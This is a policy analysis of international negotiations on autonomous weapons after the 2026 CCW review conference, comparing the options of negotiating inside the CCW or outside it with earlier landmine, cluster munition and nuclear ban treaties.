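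States can fail to agree even on a nearly finished text. A set of rules on mines other than anti-personnel mines had been available since 2005. At the third review conference in 2006, according to the United Nations record, Austria regretted that the parties had not agreed on a protocol on those mines after five years of intensive work.

Julien Thöni, the conference president, was more hopeful. He told AFP that the next two years should establish "which weapons can be forbidden" under humanitarian law and which ones states can regulate instead, The New Indian Express reported. Treaty supporters will want to use the mandate that way, but its text does not require it, because the delegates had just deleted the reference to prohibitions.

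### Opening negotiations by majority

Article 8 of the CCW provides a way to open negotiations that no single state can veto. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), an August briefing paper by Stop Killer Robots, explains the procedure. A state sends a written proposal for a protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the parties for their views. If a majority (at least 65 of the 128) agree, the Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference. States outside the CCW can take part, including Egypt, whose delegates complained in November about being excluded.

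By August, 66 parties, a majority, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, and Human Rights Watch counted 70 in September. But the proposal would fail if six of those 70 held back, and some might. France and Germany, for example, were ready to negotiate in 2025 but wanted to proceed by consensus.

Under Article 8, any member could also veto a protocol at the adoption stage, because the CCW's members adopt protocols by consensus. To outvote Russia, they would first have to accept Rosert's view that they are free to vote. Russia would then probably dispute the protocol's validity.

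An Article 8 conference would still change the politics, because Russia would have to block a finished treaty in front of any state that wanted to attend. In November, it only had to object to a few words in a closed meeting.

The November decision does not rule this out, since a party can make an Article 8 proposal at any time. But governments that have just agreed to two years of drafting may be reluctant to start a rival process within the same convention.

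### Three treaties made elsewhere

| Weapon banned | Who convened the talks | Adopted | Notable states outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | Canada and its partners | 1997 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |
| Cluster munitions | Norway and its partners | 2008 | The same six, plus Brazil, Türkiye and Ukraine |
| Nuclear weapons | UN General Assembly | 2017 | All nine nuclear-armed states and every NATO member |

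The landmine ban came after CCW members tightened their rules on mines in May 1996 but did not ban them. That October, Canada hosted a meeting in Ottawa of governments that supported a ban and invited them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty, which was still unwritten. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea. The others refused, and 122 states signed the treaty without the United States.

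Norway used the same method for cluster munitions. When the 2006 review conference failed to agree on negotiating a ban, Norway announced its own process. In February 2007, 46 governments committed to finishing a treaty by the end of 2008, and 107 adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008.

Supporters of a nuclear ban went through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to convene a conference. The following July, 122 states voted for the treaty. Human Rights Watch (2022) examined all three cases as models for a treaty on autonomous weapons and found that each process grew out of states' frustration.

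### Effects on states that stayed out, and on members that left

The landmine ban influenced some countries that never joined. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, and the legal trade in them has almost ended. The cluster munitions ban had a similar effect on industry. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016. But the American limits on these weapons were partly a matter of national policy, which the United States could change. It sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024. Russia has used both extensively there.

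The nuclear ban has had less effect on the states that have nuclear weapons. None has joined the treaty or given up a warhead because of it.

Some members of the other two treaties have also left. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions ban in March 2025, the first state to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine ban that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Al-Monitor (2026) attributes the European withdrawals from the landmine ban to threats from Russia. Ukraine said in 2025 that it was suspending the landmine ban. However, the treaty has no provision for suspension, and a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

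The withdrawals were damaging because members had promised to give up these weapons even in wartime, a point the ICRC (2025) stressed about the cluster munitions ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure from countries that border Russia. Finland is on Reaching Critical Will's list of 42 states that were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons in 2025, but the other four countries that left the landmine ban are not. So a government can leave one ban and still support talks on another weapon, though Finland would probably want rules that let it use autonomous drones against an invading army.

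### The case for leaving

On the day the conference ended, Løvold of Lex International wrote that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would have to pursue binding rules "elsewhere". That goes too far, because Article 8 offers another way to open negotiations inside the CCW, but the CCW's record does support looking elsewhere. Human Rights Watch had already predicted in 2022 that the CCW would continue to stagnate, and recommended an alternative forum.

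Stop Killer Robots was less definite. In its published remarks after the conference, it criticised the delay and the weak mandate but did not name a new forum. In August, though, it had written that starting mattered more than the choice of forum, and that states that value international law should go ahead even if others refuse.

Leaving the CCW would also allow a stricter treaty. The campaign and the Red Cross both want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the campaign complains that the expert group has not addressed these weapons. Russia or the United States could block such a ban inside the CCW, but in a separate process supporters could adopt it by vote, as the rules for the landmine talks allowed.

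Failure in the CCW could help supporters make a treaty elsewhere. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, published after an earlier failure there, cites political scientist Margarita Petrova's argument that stigmatising states that use a veto is an important step in building a new norm. On this view, the years in the CCW gave supporters proof that they had tried. But failure alone is not enough. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots made a similar argument in December 2021, when it said that conditions resembled those before the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, and five years later no government had acted on it.

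A General Assembly process would include countries that have not joined the CCW. Alexander Kmentt, Austria's ambassador in Geneva and one of the architects of the nuclear ban, pointed out in April that the convention has few members in South-East Asia and neighbouring regions, although cheap autonomous weapons will spread everywhere (Kmentt 2026, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*). He also wanted governments to discuss the risk of accidental escalation, the spread of these weapons to armed groups, and human rights law, which the expert group largely excludes because it focuses on humanitarian law.

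Kmentt hoped the CCW would negotiate from the expert group's text. He saw the General Assembly as a way to put pressure on the CCW and to cover subjects it had missed, but he did not call for a breakaway treaty.

### The case for staying

Japan, South Korea and South Africa want to keep the talks in a forum that includes the major military powers. According to the UN transcript, Türkiye also argued in September that discussions were most productive when held in the CCW and by consensus, but it opposes a binding instrument in any case.

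States can support the CCW without trying to avoid a treaty. In 2023 Varella and Acheson recorded Cuba, Guatemala, South Africa and Spain as supporting both a binding instrument and work in the CCW. The United States and India also wanted to keep the issue in the CCW. Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2025 that the convention remained an important part of international law and that states must oppose attempts to undermine it.

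A second argument is that governments may agree on more than the public debate suggests. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* criticises "ban or bust" thinking for hiding possible smaller steps. States might, for instance, agree on how to test these weapons while disagreeing about a treaty. The argument is a good reason to use the expert group's sessions, but it does not explain how a smaller step would lead to binding rules.

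Keeping Russia in the talks also does not guarantee that it will obey the result. Russia has accepted the CCW's amended rules on mines, yet according to Varella and Acheson, Britain spoke for 46 delegations in 2023 to express concern about reports that Russia was breaking its CCW obligations in Ukraine.

However, if supporters of strict rules make their own treaty on autonomous weapons, they may later have to choose between a weak rule for the major powers and no rule. Supporters of the 2008 ban on cluster munitions faced this choice when the United States and other states outside the ban backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have prohibited only some of these weapons. About 50 states objected in 2011, mainly because they feared the protocol would legitimise weapons that the ban covered, and the proposal failed.

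States can pursue both routes for now. Talks on cluster munitions continued in the CCW while Norway and its partners wrote their treaty, and governments could likewise attend the expert group in March 2027 while preparing talks elsewhere.

### Has any government moved since the conference?

By early December 2026, no government appeared to have announced a separate treaty process, an Article 8 proposal or a plan for a negotiating conference under the General Assembly. Governments may be discussing these options privately.

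Three days after the conference, Deen (2026) quoted Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Rauf thought the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it remained blocked. But he expected that decision to depend on the 2027 and 2028 talks and on whether the majority had the political will to move.

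UN Secretary-General António Guterres, one of the main advocates of a treaty, leaves office at the end of 2026, according to ABC News. His successor would receive any Article 8 proposal made in 2027.

### Do the conditions for the earlier bans still hold?

Enough states are willing to begin. In August Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries that support a binding treaty, nearly three times the 46 that made the first commitment in Norway's process. A General Assembly process would need a majority of the states voting. The October resolution won 163 votes, but these do not guarantee that majority, because the resolution asked the CCW to act and did not set up a rival conference.

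Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand could also plausibly lead such an effort. They helped to lead the cluster munitions talks and sponsored the one-year plan for a protocol on autonomous weapons. But none has taken the role that Canada and Norway played in earlier treaties. The new mandate gives them a reason to wait, whereas Norway acted just after the CCW refused to negotiate.

The human toll of autonomous weapons is much less clear than that of landmines was. In the mid-1990s, a common estimate was that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, and surgeons could show what had caused the injuries. The best-documented case of an autonomous weapon killing civilians involves three deaths, and even in that case the software may not have chosen a target before the crash.

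Armies' existing use of autonomous weapons does not rule out a treaty, since armies also used mines and cluster munitions before treaties banned them. Sources disagree about how widely autonomous weapons are used. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes them as a fast-spreading reality, while activists told the Associated Press that armies had used such drones in some instances but not yet on a wide scale. Governments with no autonomous weapons would have less to give up now than in five years.

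The larger obstacle is that these weapons are becoming more useful. In 1997, many armies thought they could manage without anti-personnel mines. But autonomous drones can resist jamming and need no pilot, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, according to Stanciuc. By joining a treaty, governments would give up a weapon before they knew how much they might need it.

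Software also makes compliance harder to check. Members of the landmine ban have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, which other governments could count, but nobody can count targeting software in the same way. The ban has no permanent inspectorate and relies heavily on members' own reports and on campaigners who investigate suspected use. Those campaigners can identify a mine by looking at it, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it is autonomous.
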